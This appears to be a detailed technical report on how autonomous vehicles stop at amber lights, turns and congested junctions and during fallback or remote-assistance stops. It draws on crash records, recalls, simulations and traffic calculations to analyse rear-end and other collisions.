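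The closer the following driver is, the more the stop will probably surprise them. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and allowing 5 metres for the AV, the following car is about 78 metres, or five seconds, from the line. At that distance, 87% of drivers would stop for the light anyway. With a gap of half a second, the following car is only four seconds from the line, where 44% of drivers go on, so its driver may well be planning to follow the AV through. However, these percentages come from drivers who were free to choose whether to stop, and a driver with a car in front may be influenced by what it does.

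The close follower also has less time to correct a wrong guess. If the AV brakes at 2.7 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s², the two-car stopping condition gives a driver 1.5 seconds behind up to 2.8 seconds to start braking after the AV does. A driver half a second behind has 1.6 seconds, barely more than Green's figure for a surprised response, and has even less time after speeding up to catch the light. A gentle stop from 50 metres should therefore cause few collisions unless the follower is very close, looking elsewhere or accelerating.

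### How little the crash record shows

Hardly any crash evidence bears directly on an AV's decision whether to stop at an amber light. Andriola and colleagues found no case involving this decision in the companies' narratives, so they recommended experiments in which people drive among simulated AVs.

FHWA's field study *Investigation of Key Automated Vehicle Human Factors Safety Issues Related to Infrastructure* (2025) set out to compare how people and an automated shuttle respond to an amber light, but there were too few amber lights for the comparison. In the study, 57 people each drove 16 times through a junction in Merrifield, Virginia. Researchers also tracked the shuttle, which used the junction at less than 10 mph. The researchers expected the shuttle to respond more consistently than people and to stop more often.

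The light changed from green to amber in 55 of the human drivers' usable approaches, and the driver went through in only one. The researchers counted approaches from 150 metres out, more than 13 seconds away at the 25 mph limit, so many drivers were probably too far away to have a real choice. The shuttle met a change from green to amber in seven of its 77 approaches, so the team had to drop the comparison and looked instead at all approaches that began on green. Human drivers seemed more likely than the shuttle to get through, but the difference was not statistically significant.

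Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation. It stopped if it was 1.93 seconds or more from the line when the light turned amber, and continued if it was 1.64 seconds or less away. Fewer than one in 20 of the human drivers in the American field data stopped from about two seconds away, so a driver behind this software would often wrongly expect it to continue. But the software crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as human drivers do, so it is a poor guide to how commercial robotaxis behave.

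The simulation study *Should automated vehicles stop at yellow lights?* modelled AVs that braked abruptly for amber, at rates based on observations of real AVs. Red-light running fell almost to zero, but rear-end collisions rose by up to 48% and crashes became more severe. That result depends on how the simulated drivers behind the AVs respond, and no crash data yet confirm it.

In the best-known crash involving an AV and an amber light, the AV kept going. In March 2017, an Uber Volvo in trial operation was travelling at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone in Tempe, Arizona. A Honda driver turning left from the opposite direction crossed two lanes of queued traffic and hit the Volvo in the third. The Volvo struck a traffic pole and ended up on its side, but nobody was seriously hurt.

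An Uber employee in the car told police that the light had turned amber as the Volvo entered the junction and that the queue had created a blind spot, according to Bloomberg. The police did not fault the Uber car. One witness said it was "trying to beat the light", but Uber told Business Insider that the car had held its speed. It said its cars always drove through an amber light at their current speed if they had time to get through.

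If the employee was right about the timing, no rule about amber would have prevented the crash, because even an AV that responds in 0.3 seconds needs 52 metres to stop comfortably from 38 mph. Driving past a queue at that speed with a blocked view seems to be the larger problem. If the light changed earlier, the car could have had room to stop but continued under Uber's rule. The published accounts don't establish when the light changed.

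### Choosing a policy

The simplest policy is to stop whenever the AV can. This nearly eliminates red-light running, and it fits the law everywhere if "can" means "can stop safely". The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how hard the AV is allowed to brake. At 35 mph, an AV 25 metres from the line could still stop by braking at 6 m/s². A driver 1.5 seconds behind would be 3.4 seconds from the line, a distance at which about two-thirds of drivers continue. If that driver took 1.5 seconds to respond and braked at 5 m/s², the car would hit the AV at about 14 mph. An AV limited to comfortable braking would avoid the harshest stops, because it would continue whenever it was closer than 45 metres.

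Imitating human drivers would make the AV's behavior more familiar, but it would also copy their violations. Of the 4,820 drivers in McGee and colleagues' dilemma zone, 127 (2.6%) ran the red light. A fleet that behaved the same way and met amber in that zone 1,000 times a day would run about 26 red lights daily. The first car to set off from the cross street typically takes about four seconds to reach the path of a car running the red, which gives a slightly late car some protection. There is less protection if a cross-street car arrives at speed just after its light turns green, because it reaches that path sooner.

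Copying how often human drivers stop at amber wouldn't make an individual AV predictable. If it stopped at random in a quarter of cases from 50 metres away, those stops would surprise drivers who expected it to go. Human drivers also differ from one another. In *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024), one driver had a 53.3% probability of running a red light, while two others drove on equally often but differed greatly in how often they ran the red.

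An AV could instead stop only where most people would. At 35 mph, that would mean stopping if it is about 60 metres or more from the stop line when the light turns amber. However, if the amber lasts 3.6 seconds, a car that continues from 56 to 60 metres away crosses the line on red.

Another policy is to take account of the gap behind. With a driver half a second behind, an AV 50 metres from the line in a permissive state could reasonably continue, since it would cross on amber and avoid a stop that leaves little margin. From 60 metres it should stop, because it would otherwise cross on red. Stopping from there requires braking at only 2.2 m/s², which gives the same driver two seconds to respond. In a permissive state, the AV could therefore lawfully avoid most of the hardest stops.

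This policy requires reliable data on how long the amber lasts at each signal. American guidance allows anything from three to six seconds, and an AV 50 metres away can reach the line in 3.6 seconds but not in three. The AV also has to predict what the follower will do, and *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a study of stop-or-go prediction, argues that this takes more than a snapshot of the situation when the light changes. Going on also carries a risk for other road users, since a driver waiting to turn across the AV's path, as in Tempe, may expect it to stop. Some drivers may also learn to tailgate AVs if doing so makes them go on.

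The AV could avoid much of the problem if the signal sent it advance notice of when the green would end. Suppose an AV that kept its speed would be 50 metres from the line when amber appeared, and the notice arrives five seconds before then. If the AV instead slows at 0.5 m/s² for those five seconds, it will be 56 metres away and travelling at 29 mph when amber appears. It will then be 4.3 seconds from the line, where about two-thirds of drivers stop, and can stop by braking at less than 1.7 m/s².

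Experiments with human drivers suggest that advance notice leads to earlier slowing and more stopping. In a driving-simulator study that FHWA cites, 28% of drivers stopped without a countdown, compared with 70% of those who saw one for the last three seconds of green. In another simulator study, drivers who received advance warnings slowed earlier and stopped more often, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiments in the Dilemma Zone*. In Merrifield, FHWA's team concluded that a countdown inside the car had the expected effect on stopping. But nearly everyone on those approaches stopped with or without it, so the results can't show that it made people more likely to stop.

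Supplying the information proved difficult at Merrifield. The signal there adjusted its timing to traffic, so the countdown could jump from 30 seconds to 15 and usually became steady only in the last 10 to 14 seconds. That would still have been early enough for the AV in the example. But the signal data were missing or unreliable for 83 of the 912 human approaches, and an AV needs another policy for those cases and for junctions that broadcast nothing. Slowing while the light is still green could also surprise a driver behind who has no countdown, so the AV has to start early enough to slow gently.

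## Moving through turns and congested junctions without false starts

In a turn or a congested junction, an AV may have to make several decisions within a few metres, rather than the single decision it makes at an amber light, and it can reverse any of them when another car or a pedestrian appears. In a false start, the AV sets off and then stops before clearing the turn or junction. By then the driver behind has usually begun to follow and may be looking elsewhere.

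### Turning right on red

At most American junctions, a driver may turn right on red after a full stop, provided they give way to cross traffic and to people on the crossing. The driver behind an AV expects it to make this stop at the line because the light is red.

The AV may then have to move forward to see past a parked car or a vehicle in the next lane. It has not yet decided to turn, but the driver behind sees it leave the line and may think it has found a gap. That driver moves up too and looks left for a gap, perhaps the same one.

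Next the AV has to decide whether the gap is long enough and whether the crossing on its path is clear. If it sets off and then stops for a cyclist, the driver behind may think it has gone, because it was moving and the road to the left looks empty. That driver may then bump into the AV at walking pace, as in the earlier worked example.

Two collisions at one junction in Mountain View in 2016 seem to have followed false starts. Within a month, drivers ran into the back of two Fireflies, prototype cars that Waymo has since retired. According to Transport Topics, both cars had stopped to yield to oncoming traffic while preparing to turn right. The repetition suggests that the layout of the junction, or the way the cars handled it, played a part. But two collisions are too few to be sure, and the article does not mention what the signal showed or how far the cars had moved before they stopped.

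An AV can avoid many of these false starts by checking the crossing and its whole path before it commits to the turn. It can also wait for green, because the law allows but does not require a turn on red. Waiting may annoy the driver behind, but it doesn't suggest that the AV is leaving.

### Turning across oncoming traffic

In countries that drive on the right, an AV turning left without a green arrow has to cross oncoming traffic. When the light turns green, it can either wait at the line or pull forward and wait in the middle of the junction. If it pulls forward, the driver behind will probably expect it to take the next reasonable gap, and may pull up close to follow it through.

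The AV then has to choose a gap. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from the University of Michigan research centre Mcity, describes the task as clearing a "conflict zone" before the next oncoming vehicle arrives. It raises the question of whether a safety margin of two or five seconds would be enough, and whether ten seconds would make the AV look too timid.

A rough calculation shows what caution costs. Suppose the AV must travel 15 metres from a standstill before its rear bumper is out of the oncoming lanes. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it takes

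√(2 × 15 / 2) ≈ 3.9 seconds

or 4.2 seconds with a response time of 0.3. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of at least g seconds is

(e^(qg) − 1)/q − g

| Gap the AV requires | Margin after crossing | Average wait, 600 oncoming cars an hour | Average wait, 1,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.8 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| 7 s | 2.8 s | 6 s | 21 s |
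| 10 s | 5.8 s | 16 s | 71 s |

These waits are approximate because real traffic arrives in bunches. They still show why a margin that seems merely careful on a quiet road can keep a vehicle waiting through a whole green light on a busy one.

Human drivers often reduce their crossing time by edging forward while they wait. A car already rolling at 2 metres per second covers the same 15 metres in 3.0 seconds instead of 3.9. But if no gap appears, the car has to stop again, and the driver behind may have thought it was starting the turn.

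An AV that finds a gap in oncoming traffic may start its turn and then have to stop halfway for people crossing the street it is entering. A driver following it through the same gap is accelerating at that moment and also has to watch for oncoming cars. The AV should therefore start the turn only when it expects both the oncoming lanes and the crossing to be clear.

Some false starts come from the way software decides whether to yield. Gulzar's *Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving* describes a research system that predicts collisions between the AV's planned path and other vehicles, then makes a yes-or-no decision to yield. In tests on real data, it got through 87% of the places where it might have to yield. A yes-or-no decision is easy to act on, but a small change in the prediction can flip it.

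Suppose an AV requires a one-second margin. It predicts 1.1 seconds and sets off. Half a second later, the oncoming car has sped up slightly and the predicted margin has fallen to 0.9 seconds, so the AV stops, although it would still have cleared the lane before the car arrived. One remedy is to require a larger margin for starting than for continuing, for example two seconds to set off and half a second to carry on. By the formula above, raising the starting margin from one second to two adds about 1.6 seconds to the average wait at 600 oncoming cars an hour, and nearly six seconds at 1,200.

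### Crossing when the exit is blocked

California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to enter a junction, even on a green light, unless there is enough space on the far side for their vehicle, so that they don't block cross traffic. The UK's Highway Code has a similar rule for junctions marked with a yellow box, with an exception for drivers waiting to turn right across oncoming traffic.

As an AV approaches a junction, it first has to decide whether the queue beyond will leave it room. The driver behind sees a green light but may not be able to see the queue past the AV, so a late stop at the line will surprise them. A driver hit a Google Lexus in this situation in July 2015. If the AV recognises the blocked exit early, it can slow gently and give the driver behind more time to respond.

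An AV at the stop line has to decide when to enter the junction. Suppose the junction is 20 metres wide and the AV needs 7 metres beyond it, 5 for its own length and 2 for a gap to the car ahead. That car starts 2 metres in front of the AV and moves off with the queue at 3 metres per second. It must travel 25 metres before there is room for the AV, which takes just over eight seconds. Meanwhile, the driver behind the AV sees a green light and a junction that is emptying.

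Human drivers in dense traffic often enter a junction before there is room for them on the far side. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead would reach the far side at about the moment an AV that waited for room set off. This works unless the queue stops, which leaves the driver stuck in the path of the cross traffic. Karl Iagnemma, who then ran the self-driving software company NuTonomy, told Transport Topics that people break rules "in a safe and principled way" and that AVs might have to do the same to avoid causing bottlenecks.

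An AV that enters a junction before its exit is clear can create a much larger bottleneck. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reprints a social media post about six Cruise cars that stood at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes and brought traffic to a standstill. The post gives no reason for the stop, but an AV stuck in a junction could cause the same kind of obstruction.

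Crossing the line and then stopping a metre or two later is probably the worst thing an AV can do for the driver behind. The AV then blocks the crossing, and its movement has signalled to the driver behind that it is leaving. A steady wait at the line is easier to understand, but impatient drivers may pull round the AV, and others may turn into the space it was waiting for.

### False starts in the crash reports

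Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, looked for patterns like these in 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019. All the crashes happened during trials, and the AV had been driving itself until the collision or until the safety driver took over. The researchers sorted the crashes into seven groups by their sequence of events, using the method that Andriola and colleagues later applied to a larger set.

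Song and colleagues called one group of crashes "hesitation" and described its typical sequence as stopping, proceeding and stopping again. The group contained 13 crashes, or 8% of the total. All 13 happened at junctions, 12 were rear-end collisions, and one caused an injury.

Only five of the 13 chains contain the full sequence of stop, start and second stop. In another, the AV set off and then slowed. In four, it stopped, set off and was hit, with no second stop recorded. The other three include stops and starts by the second vehicle, and in one of those a third vehicle pushed the second vehicle into the AV. None of the 13 chains includes a safety driver taking over, so the automated system seems to have made the second stops itself.

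False starts account for five crashes, or 3% of the sample, but the true share may be higher. In 38 of the 57 crashes in the largest group, the narrative gave only two events, an AV that stopped and a vehicle that hit it. Some of those AVs may have moved off before stopping. Of another 15 crashes in a "yield" group, 14 were rear-end collisions, and two involved an AV that was turning right when it yielded.

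The sequences may be more useful for prevention than the percentages. Song and colleagues proposed building test scenarios around them. For example, a developer could take the sequence in which the AV stops, starts and stops again, place a simulated driver behind it, and vary the distance between the cars and where that driver is looking. This would test whether the software avoids false starts and whether the driver can cope with the ones that remain.

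### Watching the hesitation on video

Video can also capture hesitations that don't end in a crash. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at the universities of Copenhagen and Stockholm, has studied such footage for years. According to Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist*, most of the 93 videos in his earlier collection showed Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and only nine showed Google's self-driving cars.

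For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts riding in Waymos and Teslas. They examined individual encounters closely instead of counting events across the whole set. Their main finding was that the cars had trouble deciding when to yield and recognising when someone was yielding to them.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one encounter between a self-driving car and a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street, away from any crossing. As the car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the pavement. The passenger wound down the window and shouted an apology, explaining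 that it was a self-driving car.

In that encounter, each side gave way and then both went at once. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown and Hannah Pelikan, of Linköping University, describe the same pattern between cars. Brown filmed AVs at American four-way junctions, where drivers have to work out who arrived first. The AVs stopped and took a long time to decide. When one set off, it sometimes moved at the same moment as another car and stopped again, leaving the other driver unsure whether the AV was going.

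Human drivers settle encounters at turns and congested junctions quickly because they respond to small changes in each other's speed. In *Designing Motion*, Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen (2022) studied video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States, and found that road users coordinate through movement as well as formal rules. Pelikan argues that traffic has no "time-out mode", so an automated vehicle that stops because it is uncertain can create a new problem. She thinks the vehicle should accelerate promptly if people are making room for it.

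These studies are good evidence of how a misunderstanding unfolds, but they can't show how common it is, because enthusiasts are more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one. Some of the cars in *The Halting Problem* were also Teslas with a human driver responsible for them. The researchers studied the people negotiating with the AV, and seldom the driver behind it.

### If everyone knows the AV will yield

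Better timing would not solve every yielding problem, because people may also learn to take advantage of a cautious car. Urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which models a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car, where each gains by going first but both lose if they collide. Pedestrians hold back today partly because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If they know an AV will always stop, they can walk out whenever they like, and AVs will make slow progress in busy cities.

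The same game applies to two drivers at a junction. The delays in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Human driver waits | Human driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **AV waits** | Both lose 5 seconds | AV loses 3 seconds |
| **AV goes** | Human driver loses 3 seconds | Collision |

Let p be the human driver's estimate of the chance that the AV will go, and let a collision cost that driver the equivalent of C seconds. Going costs pC on average, and waiting costs 3p + 5(1 − p), so it pays to go if

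p < 5/(C + 2)

If the AV always waits, the probability p that it goes is zero, and the human driver should always go. But if even a minor collision takes an hour to deal with, C is 3,600 seconds and the threshold for p is about 1 in 720. A driver who thinks the AV might go even slightly more often than that has a reason to wait.

This is one reply to Millard-Ball, because an AV can deter other drivers without being aggressive if its yielding isn't perfectly predictable. But the calculation exaggerates the deterrent, because real drivers don't have to choose blindly. They can start to move, watch the AV brake, and then go.

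A second reply is that a moving AV cannot always yield, however cautious its software is. At 20 mph, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and emergency braking at 7 m/s², it needs more than 8 metres to stop, so anyone who steps out closer than that cannot rely on it stopping in time. An AV waiting at a junction poses no such threat, so people can most easily keep going ahead of it there. A false start makes this worse because it shows them that the AV will give way even after it has begun to move.

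The Autopian's *Waymo report suggests automated vehicles are better at avoiding crashes than humans* describes a driver stuck between two Waymos at a green light. The one in front would not enter the junction because people kept crossing ahead of it, apparently confident that it would not push through. This single anecdote from an opinion piece doesn't show how often people exploit AVs. Laws and courtesy also restrain people, and Millard-Ball himself considered that cities might respond with stricter rules for pedestrians.

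An AV can also make its yielding depend on what the other driver does. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with 50 New York drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver met the AV 12 times at junctions without traffic lights, and the AV matched the driver's speed so that both arrived together. In some encounters the AV always slowed, and in others it always went straight through. In the rest, a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers decided when to go. Participants felt less stress and hesitated less with this responsive AV.

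The result supports responsive driving over a fixed policy of yielding or going, but it leaves Millard-Ball's problem open. Each participant met each kind of AV only four times, which gave them little chance to learn to exploit it. The "always yield" car rolled slowly to the edge of the junction and then drove through, so it was less passive than its name suggests. The experiment also did not measure what a driver behind the AV would do.

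### When the AV expects others to yield

An AV can also make the opposite mistake, moving when it wrongly expects another driver to yield. In February 2016, a Google Lexus being tested in Mountain View was preparing to turn right and had moved to the right side of a wide lane to pass cars waiting at the light. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped. After the light turned green, it let some cars go by, then pulled back towards the centre of the lane and hit the side of a public bus. The Lexus was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt.

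According to Google's collision report, the safety driver saw the bus in the mirror about three seconds before the collision and expected it to slow or stop. At 15 mph, the bus would travel 20 metres in that time. A bus driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 2 m/s², gently enough for standing passengers, would have needed 21 metres to stop. It was therefore already too late for the bus driver to stop comfortably when the safety driver began to expect the bus to yield.

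Google accepted some responsibility and changed its software so that its cars would expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. A more general precaution is for an AV to treat another vehicle as yielding only once it has visibly begun to slow. A false start would have been much better than the collision. At 2 mph, the Lexus could have stopped within about 15 centimetres once it began braking, so rules that discourage an AV from reversing a decision must not apply when a collision is likely.

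### More assertive robotaxis

By 2025 Waymo had moved away from the extreme caution of its earlier cars. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal), Bindley (2025) reported that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. For example, Waymos would now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

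Jennifer Jeffries, a passenger who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, noticed the benefit. She used to avoid taking them downtown, and one had once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. By late 2025 she thought they handled the area as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better, though they sometimes passed very close to other cars.

The change also had drawbacks. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. A resident relayed a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop, but Waymo said its cars are designed to stop fully.

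Bindley's examples don't show whether assertive driving reduced hits from behind. Waymo told the newspaper that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure covers 100 million driverless miles and doesn't separate the newer driving style from the older one. In principle, an AV that sets off sooner could make more false starts, because if it accepts smaller gaps but stops just as readily when someone challenges it, it will abandon more turns.

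Andriola and colleagues suggested that more aggressive driving might explain why, in the years to 2023, the share of collisions with objects and on narrow streets grew while the share of turning crashes fell. That would point to a trade-off, but changes in where the companies were testing could also explain the shift.

A company could test whether greater assertiveness helps by counting false starts and minor hits from behind per thousand turns at the same junctions before and after a software change. It would also have to count side impacts and near misses with pedestrians, because an AV could avoid being hit from behind by pulling into unsafe gaps.

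## Choosing where to stop when the vehicle cannot or will not continue

An AV that abandons a turn usually moves again within seconds. Other stops last for minutes or have no apparent cause on the road. An AV may brake for something absent or harmless, make a fallback stop because it cannot continue the trip safely, wait for advice from remote staff, or pull up for a passenger. In each case, the driver behind may see only a car stopped in a lane for no obvious reason, but the safer alternatives differ.

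### Braking for something absent or harmless

In a false alarm, the AV brakes for nothing, which is called phantom braking, or for a real object that it wrongly predicts will enter its path. The driver behind sees brake lights with no queue or signal to explain them. NHTSA has investigated such braking at Cruise and Zoox. It had received no complaints about either company, and opened both cases after reviewing crash reports that the companies were required to file.

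NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022) lists three crashes and two injuries when the Cruise case opened. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), all three crashes happened in trial operation. Each time, another road user approached fast from behind, the Cruise car braked hard in response, and the other road user ran into it. Cruise wrote that its software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, that its sensors lost precision at very short range, and that the system could react wrongly to something ahead.

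The Zoox case began with two crashes in April 2024 between motorcycles and Zoox vehicles with safety drivers aboard. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox and crossed from its left side to its right. Zoox (2025) told the regulator that its software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked. Both motorcyclists were injured, according to Claims Journal (2025).

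The table draws on the companies' filings and the NHTSA documents that closed the two cases, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) and *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025).

| | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | December 2022 to August 2024 | May 2024 to March 2025 |
| Crashes to which NHTSA found that the AVs contributed | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes among these with an injury | 4 | 3 |
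| Vehicles recalled | 1,194 | 258 |
| Software changes | During 2023, and before trials restarted in May 2024 | July 2024 (test cars) and November 2024 (driverless robotaxis) |

All seven injury crashes involved a vulnerable road user. A motorcyclist can ride between lanes and end up close behind an AV within a second or two. If the AV then brakes and they collide, the rider has no bodywork for protection.

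Both companies recalled software they had already replaced, and both disputed that a recall was necessary. Cruise said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, though its recall report gives no figures. Cruise also counted eight possibly related collisions instead of ten. Zoox argued that the situations were too rare and the crashes too mild to amount to a defect. NHTSA closed the cases after seeing company data in which hard braking had become less common at Cruise and the identified faults had stopped recurring at Zoox.

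Understanding AI describes a later, similar collision. A Zoox in a left-turn lane braked because an oncoming car "accelerated abruptly", and another vehicle hit the Zoox from behind. The test driver reported an injury. It is unclear from the account whether the Zoox needed to brake.

Slowing gradually is often the safer response to a doubtful object. At 30 mph, an AV that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 13 metres. If it first slows at 2 m/s² for half a second while it checks the object again, it needs about 17 metres. If the object is 25 metres away, the AV has room for this check, and loses only 2 mph if the object turns out to be a shadow. If the object is 15 metres away, the AV has to brake hard at once. When the supposed threat is behind the AV, holding a steady speed will usually be better, because braking closes the gap faster.

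### Fallback stops on fast roads

An AV makes a fallback stop when a component fails, when it loses a connection it depends on, or when it reaches the limits of the areas or road types its company has approved. Drivers close behind see it slow, while those who arrive later find it already stopped. It is safest to stop on a shoulder or a side street, but the rules don't always require that. Nevada law calls the goal a "reasonable safe state", which may be a complete stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019).

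In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the main technical standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a fallback stop. If a vehicle pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably put it in the standard's level 3, in which a human has to be ready to take over, rather than level 4, in which the system handles its own fallback.

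Such a minimum might prevent crashes like the one on US 101 in October 2025. On a rainy Saturday morning, a routing error sent a Waymo onto the freeway just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had begun testing on freeways but had not enabled freeway driving on every vehicle, and this one could not continue. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder.

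Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles joined the freeway and drove around the stopped vehicle. Then a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck swerved right, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

The Waymo's position left merging drivers very little room. A driver who noticed the stationary car only at the end of the ramp, took 1.5 seconds to respond and braked at 5 m/s² could stop within 30 metres only if travelling at about 25 mph or less. Anyone driving faster had to move into the next lane, where traffic was probably going faster still. The account gives no speeds, so it is unclear whether the Honda's driver saw the Waymo late or misjudged the gap beside it.

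The length of the stop also mattered. Five vehicles made the manoeuvre in 138 seconds, or one every 28 seconds, so with each further minute about two more drivers had to make it. At 45 mph, the Waymo would have travelled 1.7 miles in those 138 seconds.

It would have been best to catch the routing error before the ramp. Once the car was on the freeway, driving on to the next exit still looks less dangerous than parking just beyond an entrance, even though it was raining and the company had not cleared the vehicle for freeway driving. Any AV that could reach a freeway by mistake therefore needs an approved way to leave it.

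Nobody touched the Waymo, so this crash falls outside the company's published comparison with human drivers.

In March 2026 a Waymo in Miami met roadworks and reached the edge of its service area on a freeway entrance ramp. A passenger wrote on Reddit that it "abruptly slammed on its brakes" and blocked the ramp diagonally. It stood there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came, and several cars had to swerve round it. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide that November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

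A fault that affects a whole fleet can stop many vehicles in traffic at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police said more than 100 vehicles had stopped and reported no injuries. Some cars stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and AP (2026) reported that some passengers were afraid to get out. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the longest wait was two hours.

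At least three collisions seem to have followed, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which summarises reporting by Wired. One driver said he hit a stranded robotaxi after the car in front of him suddenly changed lanes to avoid it.

That driver had less room to stop behind a stationary robotaxi than someone following an AV that brakes, because a braking car travels some distance before it stops. Suppose traffic is moving at 40 mph with 1.5 seconds between cars, and the car ahead swerves one second before it would reach the robotaxi. The next driver first sees the robotaxi from about 50 metres away. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², that driver needs 59 metres to stop, so hits the robotaxi at about 21 mph.

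凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were. A customer service agent similarly told one passenger that there was a network fault. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, after service had resumed in some outlying districts.

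If the connection was the cause, many of the cars could presumably still detect the road and steer, and so could have pulled over without help. A draft national standard completed in June 2026 would require an AV that loses its connection or its remote help to respond reasonably using its own onboard system. The Chinese government had already suspended new permits for automated driving nationwide a few weeks after the stoppage.

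### Waiting for remote help

When an AV isn't confident enough about how to handle a situation, remote staff can advise it. The driver behind may see an ordinary stop, for example at a junction, and be surprised only when the AV doesn't move off.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

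A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. Cars that block other AVs may cause more requests. Smith noticed robotaxis obstructing one another in the pictures, and suggested that staff might have to free particular vehicles first. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, the car at the head of a jam could be queued behind cars that can't move until it does.

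Waymo, whose cars got stuck, describes the backlog as the main problem in its own account. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and Smith raised the possibility that the cars could not reach remote staff. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that has no connection.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. During the emergency it also paused the service and told the fleet to pull over and park. Both measures reduce the time its cars spend in a live lane. An AV could also request help before it reaches a junction, while it can still stop at the kerb, and clear the lane if the answer is late.

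Part of this burden falls on people outside the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that emergency crews had to move the vehicles themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". The same month, a Waymo in Austin blocked ambulances during a shooting, according to Gioino.

Remote workers can also help a stopped AV move out of the way. In June 2026 an empty Zoox drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where nobody had yet put out cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that it reversed out with a remote worker guiding it. The hard stop could still have surprised a driver behind, but the AV did not stay in the firefighters' way.

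### Stopping for passengers

The most ordinary of these stops are those a passenger requests. If the kerb is full, the AV may stop in the lane, and the driver behind sees it slow mid-block with no queue or red light ahead. Understanding AI's review of serious Waymo crashes includes four in which the Waymo was hit from behind after such a stop.

In at least one San Francisco crash, another vehicle hit a Waymo stopped in a no-stopping zone. Smith told the reporters that one could judge a stopping place by asking whether it is lawful, or "would a taxi stop here?" The taxi question better reflects what other drivers expect, since they know roughly where taxis stop. But a driver who knows that taxis double-park on a street may still come round a bend too fast to avoid one.

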